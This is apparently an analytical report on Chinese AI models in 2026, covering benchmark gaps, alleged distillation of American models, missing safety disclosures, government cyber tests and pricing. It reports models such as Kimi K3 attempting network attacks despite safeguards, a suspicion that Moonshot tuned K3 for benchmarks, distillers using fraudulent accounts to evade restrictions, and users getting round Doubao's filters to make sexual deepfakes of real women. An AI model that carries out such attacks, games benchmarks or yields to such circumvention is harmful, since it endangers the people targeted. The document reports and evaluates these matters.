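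Testing each model in its preferred harness would probably raise most of the scores. It is less clear that this would favour the Chinese models, since all six models lost points when the SWE-bench team tested them without their makers' harnesses. Brand thinks closed models are really only slightly ahead of open ones, while Lambert thinks their lead is larger.

CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public tests or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with its cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Because CAISI excluded expensive models, the comparison can't show how much a customer would save by switching from Opus 4.6.

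The dispute about cost depends largely on whose capability figures are right. CAISI's reason for comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini is sensible if its own scores are right, because they put the two models close together, at 800 and 749. A buyer who trusts DeepSeek's figures would instead use Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 for the comparison, and V4 Pro would then look much cheaper.

### Why the gap depends on the test

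Tests that most models nearly solve leave little room for scores to differ. If V4 Pro solves 96% of a set of equally difficult problems, or odds of 24 to 1, a model 200 points stronger would have odds of about 75 to 1 and solve 98.7%. On PUMaC, which has 55 problems, the difference is one or two answers. On a set where V4 Pro solves half the problems, the stronger model would score 26 percentage points higher.

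The gap is also smaller on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests. For each test, the WeirdML team set score levels, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long after a closed model first reached each level an open model did so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same levels on 20 January 2025, a delay of 4.3 months.

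Chinese models trailed American ones by four to six months on nine public tests and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. The gap had been smallest around R1's release and had grown since. Counting only open Chinese models gave almost the same results.

The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train on problems like those in public tests, or choose training methods that raise the scores. This need not be deliberate cheating, because test questions can end up in training text by accident. The WeirdML team suspects that the gap is even larger on ordinary work than on private tests, since the large American companies have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models. Similarly, early users of GLM-5 found it strong at carrying out tasks but less aware of the wider situation than Claude, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*.

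Other causes may exaggerate the gap on private tests. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese companies' own services and run the models through other providers, whose faults can lower the scores. Closed models may also have had an advantage on two of the private tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ARC's organisers had sent their puzzles to closed models through the companies' own services. Testers also try more closed models than open ones, so a closed model may have reached a given score first partly by luck.

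Tests also cover different abilities, and a developer can concentrate on some of them. scaling01 shows how much the choice of test affected how far Kimi K3, Moonshot's July flagship, appeared to trail American models. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, released 1.6 and 1.2 months earlier. On Epoch's index, its preliminary score of 155.5 fell between those of two American models from February and March, a delay of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

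Some of this difference comes from FrontierMath, one of the tests in Epoch's index, on which K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Of the 35 results Moonshot had published for K3, 24 were for vision and agent tasks and none came from a serious test of advanced mathematics. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Fable 5 on 12. These results are good evidence of K3's skill at coding and using tools, but they cannot show that it was the better model overall.

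### From GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The table gives estimates of how far each of four Chinese models lagged behind the first American model to reach a similar level. The Artificial Analysis figures for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 come from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and both ranges for K3 come from scaling01. The last column comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts to the day a model's weights became public.

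| Model (2026) | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Epoch's index | CAISI | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 2.2 months | – | about 8 months | – |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 3.4 months | – | about 6 months | – |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months | – | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | – | – | – | 64 days |

Between April and June, the delay grew on the Artificial Analysis index but shrank in CAISI's tests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and judged it probably the best open model at its release. Zhipu had claimed that the model ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI's results don't support this. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 87.1% and 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

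A change of tests may explain much of the drop from eight months to six in CAISI's estimate of the gap. By the time it evaluated GLM-5.2, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, and added a new cyber test. On all seven of the software, science and mathematics tests given to both models, GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro. It did clearly better only on the cyber test they shared.

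Kimi K3 made the gap look even smaller. Arena's users ranked it first for coding web pages, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also placed above Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking. But users' votes are a poor test of how well a model handles advanced mathematics or a long programming job.

In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) accepted that K3's scores were exceptionally strong but found the model brittle, so he suspected that Moonshot had tuned it for benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but K3's FrontierMath results also suggest that its abilities were uneven. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was also well behind the leading American models on cyber tasks.

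Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Franzen (2026) explains in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot made the model by training K3 further after the main stage. K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

The tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions, so old and new scores are hard to compare. Raschka therefore used another Artificial Analysis measure, the Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed ones with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier.

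The delay was 64 days when the weights came out, and it had grown by 29 days only because 29 more days had passed. Counting from Moonshot's announcement gives 52 days. Such a figure grows daily until a better open model appears, so figures for different models are comparable only if they are counted from the same starting point. At release, K3.1 Pro's delay was 64 days, compared with 95 for K3 and 130 for R1.

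The comparison is less favourable when measured in points. In September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leading closed one on the Intelligence Index. By early December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models in November, though changes to the index may also explain part of the difference.

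The delay in matching an earlier American model also doesn't show how long a Chinese company will need to match the current one. In July, scaling01 extended the trends on Epoch's index and estimated that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Such forecasts are unreliable. In *Prediction*, Dborin used the Artificial Analysis index to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a delay of 93 days for that date.

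All these comparisons use public release dates. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese ones do, the published figures understate the American lead.

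Chinese models clearly led among those with open weights. The best American open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, with 323 points. It was 177 days behind the closed models, almost twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro.

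## The accusation of training on American models' outputs

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers have narrowed the gap partly through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Fairly good evidence, most of it private, indicates that some Chinese companies collected American models' answers on a large scale. The evidence that these answers explain most of the Chinese models' ability is much weaker.

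### What distillation can transfer

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In the original method, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible output. If the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" at 0.90 and "Sydney" at 0.06, the student learns both probabilities. DeepSeek used this method for V4, with its own specialist models as teachers.

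A customer of Claude or ChatGPT normally sees only the word "Canberra". The original method is therefore impossible with these models, as the researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The term "distillation" now mostly refers to a way of making training data. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to predict them.

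A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. A developer short of computing power can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it many times.

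This kind of training can teach a model how to approach a problem or use a tool. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that it helps most early in fine-tuning, especially when a model is being trained in a new field such as research-level physics. But a developer still needs a capable base model and the chips to train it, because the teacher model's answers don't contain its parameters or design.

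Reinforcement learning also limits what a developer can copy, because the student model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those takes most of the computing. A teacher model can supply practice problems or mark the attempts, but it can't produce the attempts for the student. Some teachers' answers also make a student worse, and Lambert notes that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one.

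### When distillation is allowed

Companies routinely distil their own models. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way, and Zhipu used earlier versions of GLM-5 to restore skills that the model had lost during training.

Whether a developer may use another company's model depends on that company's terms. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling, and treats this as lawful because K2.5 is an open model. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission for this. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

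Distillation is not illegal in itself. Toner describes the alleged Chinese campaigns as breaches of contract, though she adds that recreating a competitor's training data might count as improperly acquiring trade secrets. The film studios' complaint about Seedance, by contrast, concerned copyright.

Zhipu disclosed that it chose problems for GLM-5's reinforcement learning partly by whether stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve them. This required only a yes or no for each problem. Zhipu could have done it without training GLM-5 on the American models' text, so the disclosure doesn't prove distillation. The practice might still conflict with terms that forbid using outputs to develop a rival.

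### The companies' accusations

OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the US House Select Committee on China on 12 February, the day Zhipu announced GLM-5. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had first raised the issue privately soon after R1 came out.

OpenAI wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests, and that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect outputs automatically, according to a Reuters report in The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. If OpenAI's statements are true, they are good evidence that DeepSeek wanted the outputs, but they don't show how much it collected or how much its models improved.

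Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The post listed DeepSeek first, although DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the total.

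The accusation against MiniMax is the most detailed. Anthropic says it noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't name the MiniMax model. M2.5 is a likely candidate because it came out eleven days before the post, but M2 and M2.1 are also possible.

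Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its conclusions. It also competes with the three companies, and it used the post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. But Google reported similar activity, and Toner thinks the overall evidence that Chinese companies distil American models is strong.

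### The US government's accusations

In April, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused mainly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" distillation (Axios, 2026, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). In July he accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic had released Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3 came out, which left very little time to collect answers, train on them and finish a model. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

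Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, repeated the claim about K3 in a joint advisory on distillation campaigns in September 2026 and extended the accusations to six companies. They alleged that the companies had taken "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The table compares the agencies' claims with Anthropic's.

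| Company | Anthropic, February | US agencies, September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, among others |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Used Claude and Gemini models to improve M2 in late 2025 |
| Alibaba | Not named | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its models in late 2025 |
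| Zhipu | Not named | Had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026 |
| StepFun, a Shanghai start-up | Not named | Used Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4 |

Five companies released flagship models before the holiday, and Anthropic or the agencies named all of them except ByteDance. The claim about Zhipu and GPT-5.5 can't apply to GLM-5, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two months after GLM-5.

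Some details in the advisory are wrong or at least badly worded. The agencies list Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7 and seven months before GPT-5. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but they date this activity to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and GPT-5 came out in August. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for others to use.

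These mistakes don't disprove the campaigns, but they are a reason to be cautious about the agencies' strongest claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. The agencies infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. A large campaign shows that a company found the data worth collecting, but its model might have been nearly as good without that data.

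The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This could also harm honest customers because, according to Toner, efforts to stop distillation are likely to flag some legitimate use.

### Could the alleged volumes explain the models?

Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported for Moonshot and MiniMax contained 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That figure may be too high for a coding agent, which often writes only a short command before waiting for the result. The table shows how the total varies with exchange length.

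| Company | At 2,000 tokens per exchange | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.3 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 6.8 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 26 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |

These amounts are tiny compared with the text used in pre-training. Moonshot trained K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens, so even 85 billion would be less than 0.3% of the total. But fine-tuning uses much less data, and each example can have a larger effect. Lambert compares the estimate with the 20-billion-token fine-tuning set of Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on. MiniMax's exchanges would exceed that in all three columns, while DeepSeek's would come to less than a fifth of it.

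Another comparison suggests that MiniMax collected enough data to matter. MiniMax says it trained M2.5 in more than 200,000 coding environments. Thirteen million exchanges would be enough for Claude to demonstrate one 65-step task in each of 200,000 environments, though nobody has shown that MiniMax used Claude this way. The agencies also say that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own programming, so Anthropic may have counted some ordinary work as distillation.

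DeepSeek's exchanges look more like a small experiment. Anthropic says DeepSeek used some of them to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, which could in principle have influenced DeepSeek's model beyond the early stages of training. But if DeepSeek had used all 150,000 exchanges for grading, with 32 attempts per problem as Zhipu used for GLM-5, it would have covered only about 4,700 problems. Lambert expected the effect on V4 to be negligible.

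These figures cover only the activity that Anthropic detected on its own models. The companies may have collected much more from Claude without being detected, or from other American models. They may also have thrown away many of the answers.

Independent researchers mostly think distillation helps but is not the main cause of the Chinese companies' progress. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the American models' outputs could meaningfully improve a model's later training, though he doubts they were crucial. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that losing access to American models would not slow the Chinese companies much. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the primary factor but says there isn't enough public information to tell how much it contributes. These are informed judgements rather than measurements. The best test would be to train two copies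 of the same base model, one with the American models' outputs and one without, but only the companies have the data to do it.

Chinese companies also learned from published research. Zhipu took GLM-5's attention method from DeepSeek, and Alibaba used a method from MIT and Nvidia in Qwen3.5. Collecting a chatbot's answers could not have given them the software or chips to train these designs. Copying published ideas may matter more than inventing new ones, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that companies with less computing power are unlikely to find innovations faster than those with more.

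### The Chinese replies

Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was a distilled copy of existing models. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, credited the model's improvement to new architecture, according to the Chinese news report *Kimi K3*. His denial concerned K3 rather than K2.5, and it does not rule out that Moonshot used some American outputs in training.

The same report cites a public post by Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release but accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. But in September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The two positions are compatible, because Moonshot could have collected many answers from American models and still developed most of K3's ability through its own work.

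China's foreign ministry dismissed the agencies' advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry called distillation a "neutral technical means" that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). It added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

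The ministry is right that the technique is common, and Thinking Machines' use of K2.5 supports the ministry's point about American companies. But Moonshot had released K2.5 for others to use, while Anthropic and OpenAI complain about people getting round their restrictions. The ministry's statement, as Xinhua reported it, does not address the alleged fraudulent accounts.

Chinese officials had been somewhat more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

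The US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous and may have had reasons to favour their side, but the second view fits the independent estimates better.

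Moonshot's later releases don't settle whether it needed Claude's answers. Anthropic said in February that it had tightened its checks on new accounts, yet Moonshot's next two flagship models came closer to the American models than earlier Chinese ones had. If the checks had worked, this would be good evidence that Moonshot didn't need the answers, but the US agencies allege that it kept collecting them.

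## Safety testing and misuse

Zhipu and Moonshot published dozens of capability scores for GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, but no results on whether the models refused harmful requests or deceived users. Governments later tested newer models from both companies and found that they could carry out parts of a cyberattack, though less well than the best American models. The clearest reported case of misuse in February involved Doubao, whose weights ByteDance had kept private.

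### What the companies disclosed

Developers' safety tests usually check whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as attacking a computer network or making a weapon, whether it refuses harmful requests, and whether it deceives people. American companies normally publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out a week before GLM-5, covers all three.

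Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5*, has no safety section and no results for refusals or deception. Moonshot AI's report on K2.5 has no safety section either, and none of the more than 40 benchmarks in its main results measures refusals or deception. Both companies knew the American system-card format, since they cite Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5. But Zhipu used the card for corrections to a customer-service test, and Moonshot cited it to explain its settings for a computer-use test.

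Zhipu and Moonshot did both publish one result that a system card might list as a risk, their model's score on CyberGym. This test gives a model a general description of a known security flaw in a real open-source program, and the model has to find the flaw. Zhipu's GLM-5 succeeded at 43.2% of 1,507 tasks, up from 23.5% for its predecessor, GLM-4.7. Moonshot's K2.5 scored 41.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.6%. Both companies present CyberGym as a coding test, and neither discusses, when reporting its score, that attackers need the same skill as programmers who find flaws to fix them.

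The companies' general training aimed mostly at usefulness. Zhipu wanted GLM-5 to be correct, empathetic and good at particular tasks such as translation. Its work on correctness included reducing made-up facts, but making fewer mistakes doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to deceive people. Moonshot used AI judges to reward K2.5 for qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and strictly following instructions. The qualities it lists don't include refusing harmful instructions.

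ByteDance at least says in the introduction to its *Seedance 2.0* paper that it used a "structured safety assessment framework" throughout the model's development, but it gives no results there. The copied film characters and the voice Seedance produced from a photograph suggest that the assessment missed some obvious risks or that ByteDance released the model despite them.

The companies may have run tests that they didn't publish. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for public services that can influence opinion, so Zhipu and Moonshot have probably tested how their chatbots answer politically sensitive questions. Consistent with this, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the model Moonshot released before K2.5, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Moonshot may have trained the model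 to answer this way, or the model may have learned to do so from Chinese text. Tests of political answers would reveal little about whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

### The holiday deadline

There is no evidence that the rush to release models before Lunar New Year shortened safety testing. ChinaTalk describes the holiday as a launch deadline but does not report that anyone skipped tests to meet it. Proving that testing was shortened would require each company's original testing schedule, which neither Zhipu nor Moonshot gives in its report.

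The deadline is also a poor explanation for the missing safety results. One set of scores in Zhipu's report dates from 15 February, after GLM-5 came out, so Zhipu was still working on the report and could have added safety results. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July, with no holiday approaching, and government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

### Government tests of cyber skills

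CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on two sets of hacking tasks in November 2025. The model scored 50.5 on CVE-Bench and 40.0 on Cybench, compared with 65.6 and 73.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights were already public, did worse than K2 Thinking on CVE-Bench (42.2) but better on Cybench (49.5). K2 Thinking therefore added little to what an attacker could already download. K2.5 and GLM-5 were newer and probably more capable, so this result doesn't show that they were equally harmless.

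In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing centres, examined Kimi K3 together using two tests. The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model is given each flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, earning credit in stages up to running arbitrary code on the target. The second, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

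| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws exploited to run any code (of 41) | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |

K3 was clearly weaker than the best American models, especially at the final and most damaging stage of ExploitBench. But it completed a network attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can break into a small, badly defended network without human help once it has initial access. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

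Attacking a real company's network would be harder. The simulated network has no defenders, and the testers deliberately built a path through it. Setting off an alarm there also has no consequences, whereas at a real company the first failed attempt might put the security staff on guard against later ones.

On the other hand, the comparison overstates what attackers can get from the closed American models, because the testers turned off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks or trying to break into the network during the tests. The gap between what an attacker could get from K3 and from an American model is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

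### Why companies cannot recall published weights

ByteDance could add filters to Seedance after the launch because it had kept the weights private. Once a company publishes a model's weights, deleting the original files doesn't affect the copies other people have. In its report, Zhipu thanks 21 services that offered to run GLM-5 for customers, including ones owned by Amazon and Google. GLM-5's MIT licence allows them, and anyone else with a copy, to keep using and changing the model.

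A downloaded model runs without the company's filters unless the new operator installs similar ones. Any refusals of harmful requests that a model learns in training are part of its weights, so they come with the download, but anyone who has the weights can change them. The main practical obstacle is the hardware that a model of GLM-5's size needs, which a criminal group or a government could rent or buy.

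Testing before publication is more important for an open model because the developer can't correct a mistake once the weights are published. Moonshot, for example, offered K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their test results on 23 July, four days before that date. Zhipu published GLM-5's weights along with the finished model, so there was no such interval for testing.

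### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit the danger before publishing the weights of its next model, K3.1 Pro. Reuters reported in October that the company had removed cybersecurity material from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks to make it worse at finding and exploiting flaws while preserving its general programming skill. In Moonshot's own test of hacking ability, K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the restrictions. K3 had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

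Without the restrictions, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from K3's. The restrictions removed only 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. Writing an attack depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro is also built on K3's base model, so filtering the later training could not remove what that model had already learned.

Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would push the absolute limit of cyber ability. That standard is lenient for an open model, which can trail the best closed models and still give attackers much more capability than they had before. The more relevant comparison is with other models that people can download without safeguards. K3 had already overtaken GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open model at cyber tasks in June. K3.1 Pro did far better than K3 in Moonshot's test.

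Moonshot also argues that open models can improve security by letting more organisations check their own software. This is a real benefit, but it depends on those organisations finding and repairing flaws before attackers exploit them.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of its restrictions frank and unusual for a model launch, but notes that outsiders couldn't check the figures until the weights were released. They have been able to test the released model since 4 November. Assuming Moonshot has not shared the unrestricted version, they still can't check the 90.5% figure, so they can't confirm the size of the reduction.

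The Chinese government may soon give other developers a reason to filter their training data as Moonshot did. A week before the launch, it proposed banning exports of AI technology for creating and altering malicious software, and restricting exports of tools that find flaws automatically. Moonshot must have filtered its data before then, so the proposal probably wasn't its main reason, unless the company knew about it in advance.

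### Sexual deepfakes made with Doubao

On 16 February, the day of the Spring Festival Gala, a Chinese feminist group called NORA published an investigation of Doubao on WeChat. According to ChinaTalk, NORA found that users could easily get round the chatbot's restrictions on sexually explicit content. Doubao had apparently become Chinese users' preferred tool for making fake pornographic images of real people, known as deepfakes. Users filled Telegram channels with explicit images based on their female relatives and acquaintances. Some people used Chinese shopping sites to sell prompts they had already tested.

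ChinaTalk does not report how many images NORA found or how often Doubao refused, so the scale is uncertain. But even rare misuse can harm many people when an app is this popular. AFP's *All-in on AI* (2026) put Doubao's daily users at more than 100 million, although research firms' counts for early February were lower. If one in 100,000 of 100 million users made one such image a day, the total would be 1,000 images a day.

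According to ChinaTalk, the images clearly violate two sets of Chinese rules. The "deep synthesis" rules, in force since January 2023, require companies that offer face editing to tell users to get the consent of the person shown. Companies must also check what users submit and what the system produces. The generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, forbid pornographic content. A company that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, remove it and correct the model.

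NORA complained repeatedly to the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator responsible for these rules, and got no answer. ByteDance had not responded either when ChinaTalk published its article. The article came out only about two days after the investigation, during the holiday, so ByteDance's silence is weak evidence that it meant to ignore the problem. The regulator's silence is harder to excuse because NORA had complained more than once before publishing. The regulator announced penalties over AI content that same week, but mainly for missing labels, and a label saying that an image is fake does little to help the woman in it.

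ByteDance could have acted quickly, as it did when it suspended some of Seedance's voice features. Other companies have described suitable checks. OpenAI says that, for an image tool it released in April, it checks the user's text and pictures before the tool starts and checks the finished image before the user sees it. These checks may not catch everything, but a company that controls the whole service can run them.

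American companies had the same problem. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Harmful Deepfakes, Prompting Investigations and Institutional Withdrawals* (2026) reports that people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. The American and British governments opened investigations, and some institutions left X, the social network that includes Grok. Visibility may partly explain the difference in response, since Grok was built into a large public network, while NORA found many of Doubao's images in Telegram channels.

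## Prices, chips and investors after the releases

Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30% on 12 February, the day it released GLM-5, because its user base was growing quickly. MiniMax kept its prices low and advertised them. Both companies' revenue grew several times over in the first half of 2026, but each still lost about two dollars or more for every dollar of revenue.

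### How agents use up computing capacity

An agent resends much of its history with each request. Recode China AI estimates that agents can use 10 to 100 times as many tokens as ordinary queries.

A company can therefore run short of chips without gaining customers. If 5% of its users switch from chatting to running agents that need 50 times as many tokens, total use rises to 3.45 times its old level (0.95 + 0.05 × 50). Caching reduces the extra work somewhat, but the saved calculations take up memory. A long coding session needs far more memory than a short chat, so each chip can serve fewer people at once.

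Subscriptions make the problem worse. A customer who runs agents all day pays the same fee as one who uses the model for an hour, so the heaviest users have little reason to limit their use.

### Zhipu's price rises and usage limits

Zhipu announced its price rise on WeChat. According to Li and Cash of Reuters, it took effect immediately but did not apply to existing subscribers. Customers abroad faced larger increases, according to TrendForce's *Rising Costs and Demand Drive China’s LLM Price Jump* (2026), which cites a Chinese financial site. Their subscription prices rose by 30% to 60%, and the price of GLM-5 through the API rose by 67% to 100%.

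Sources disagree about whether the rise came before or after the launch. ChinaTalk puts it the day before, and Recode China AI puts it days after. Zhipu announced the rise on Thursday 12 February, according to a report by Li and Cash that day, and its release log gives the same date for GLM-5. The two events therefore fell on the same day in Beijing, or a day apart if the launch is dated to 11 February.

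Zhipu's explanation is believable, since TrendForce describes the coding service as under constant heavy load. But the higher price did not reduce use by existing subscribers, and could only slow new sign-ups and help pay for more chips. Some of the increase may also have covered the cost of running GLM-5, which uses a quarter more computation per token than GLM-4.5.

Zhipu began limiting existing subscribers on 30 April, when it stopped automatically renewing old plans that had no weekly usage limit. On 30 July it introduced credit-based plans and began charging off-peak rates for weekend use, which gives customers a reason to move work to times when its chips are less busy.

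Prices kept rising. On 8 April, Zhipu charged 8% to 17% more for GLM-5.1, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Price War Is Over. The Revenue War Has Begun* (2026). Zhipu's average API price rose about 101% between the start of the year and late August, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Customers' token use grew more than 40-fold over the same period. Customers accepted the higher prices, but they were also getting better models, so these figures don't show how many would have paid double for the same model.

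### MiniMax's low prices

MiniMax could charge less because M2.5 has a quarter as many active parameters as GLM-5, so the same chips can produce several times as many tokens. The company kept the previous model's price and promised an hour of work for $1.

The difference was smaller for subscriptions. In February, ChinaTalk found that a year of MiniMax's high-speed Max plan cost $800 and its Ultra plan $1,500. Zhipu's Max plan cost $960 for the first year and $672 after that, while Moonshot's most expensive plan cost $1,908. The plans may allow different amounts of use, so the cheapest isn't necessarily the best value.

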